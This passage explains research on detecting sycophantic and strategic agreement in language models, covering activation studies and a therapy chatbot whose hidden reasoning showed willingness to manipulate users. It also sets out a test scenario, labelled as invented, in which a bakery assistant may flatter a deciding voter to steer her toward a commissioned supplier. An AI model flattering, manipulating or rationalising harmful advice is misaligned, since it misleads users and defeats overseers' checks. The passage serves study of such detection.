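*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines how a user's wrong opinion changes a model's answers to factual questions. The study ran each question with and without the opinion, then copied activations from the run without it into the run with it to see where this restored the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, and the model selected its answer from layer 17 onwards.

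In one model, a small set of attention heads, components that move information between words, carried the user's opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophantic errors and barely affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. In the two other models tested, the opinion was spread over more heads. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible, so a detector built for one kind of pressure could miss another. A developer could check whether these heads carry Priya's opinion more strongly when she has the deciding vote. So far, though, the work covers only factual questions from a single user.

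The purpose behind a model's agreement is harder to detect from its activations than the agreement itself. Jain and colleagues trained a detector on role-played flatterers and other agreeable characters. It worked poorly without the role-play until they corrected for the difference, and then it reached 81.7% accuracy. Adding the flattery direction to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, but removing it from a flattering run had very little effect. The model evidently has other ways to produce the same behaviour, so removing the direction would not reliably prevent it.

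No study appears to have found a direction in a model's activations for agreeing with people now in order to influence them later. To find one, researchers would need reliable examples of a model doing this.

### Reading written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the bakery's assistant wrote in that reasoning that backing Daniel now would make him easier to persuade on Friday, that would be the most direct evidence of purpose a developer could get.

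Williams and colleagues gave their trained therapy chatbot a hidden place to reason. Its reasoning sometimes showed that it was willing to manipulate users, but it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, which sometimes required misreading the user's description. The model had not written any reasoning during training, so training seems to have distorted its reasoning indirectly. When asked afterwards to explain itself, it also gave rationalisations.

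If a model's written reasoning shows no plan to gain influence, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't using this strategy. Research has found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. And if training has only given an assistant a habit of endorsing people who are about to vote, it may have no plan to write down.

### A test with a deciding vote

The following test and its results are invented. Researchers have compared checkpoints and varied how much authority a speaker has, but nobody seems to have combined these steps to look for influence through agreement.

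In a simulated bakery chat, Priya makes a false claim that has nothing to do with Halden, for example, that cardboard prices have doubled since spring. In 400 runs, the chat shows that her vote will decide which supplier wins. In another 400, it shows that the group has already settled the matter without her. Everything else stays the same.

The model endorses the claim 38% of the time when Priya holds the deciding vote and 26% when she does not. The standard error of this 12-point gap is

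√(0.38 × 0.62/400 + 0.26 × 0.74/400) ≈ 0.033

or about 3.3 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5.6 to 18.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers used only a few false claims, one unusual claim could produce most of the gap, so they should use many claims and look at each one separately.

They then repeat the test on an earlier checkpoint, which endorses the claim 30% of the time with the deciding vote and 25% without it. The gap is 5 points at this checkpoint and 12 at the later one, but the 7-point increase has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,600 runs of each version at each checkpoint, the standard error would fall to about 2.3 points, and an increase of the same size would be convincing.

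To see what the model does next, the testers tell it that its operator earns a commission from Halden, then let each conversation continue until it recommends a supplier. Judges who don't know who holds the deciding vote score how hard the model pushes each member and note which drawbacks it leaves out. If the model endorses Priya's false claims and later pushes her hardest towards Halden, it has shown both excess and steering. But any salesperson would concentrate on the person who decides, so this doesn't show that the model endorsed her claims in order to steer her.

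### Could it just be deference?

The model may simply give too much weight to what high-status people say. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes this tendency, called authority bias, as well documented in humans. A deciding vote makes Priya sound senior, so a model with the same bias would produce the 12-point gap without any plan to influence her.

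There is some evidence that models have this bias. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), five models were markedly more sycophantic when several authority figures backed an answer than when one did. But *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a study in which a user's stated level of expertise changed sycophancy by no more than 4.4 points. The paper argues that recognised roles, such as a board-certified physician, matter more than descriptions of skill. A title such as "chair" or "finance manager" might therefore affect a model more than a remark that Priya knows a lot about cardboard.

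Changing the scenario can help separate deference from a plan.

| Change to the scenario | If the model is planning | If it defers to status |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has nothing to gain from the vote | The gap should shrink or disappear | The gap should remain |
| Priya has already cast the deciding vote | The gap should shrink or disappear | The gap should mostly remain |
| Owen chairs but has no vote, and a new hire decides | It should favour the new hire | It should favour Owen |

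Suppose that, without a commission, the model endorses Priya's claims 37% of the time when she has the deciding vote and 26% of the time when she doesn't. The gap is then 11 points, almost the same as before, so deference becomes the more likely explanation.

These changes would not rule out a habit that training had created. If a developer had rewarded an assistant whenever users accepted its recommendations, it might have learned to endorse people with deciding votes even when it had nothing to gain, just as a deferential model would. To test for this, the developer could train two copies from the same checkpoint on the same conversations and reward only one for accepted recommendations. If the gap grew only in that copy, the reward would be the likely cause. The developer would still have to give both copies the scenario with Owen and the new hire, to check that the reward had not simply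 made the copy more deferential to anyone who sounded senior.
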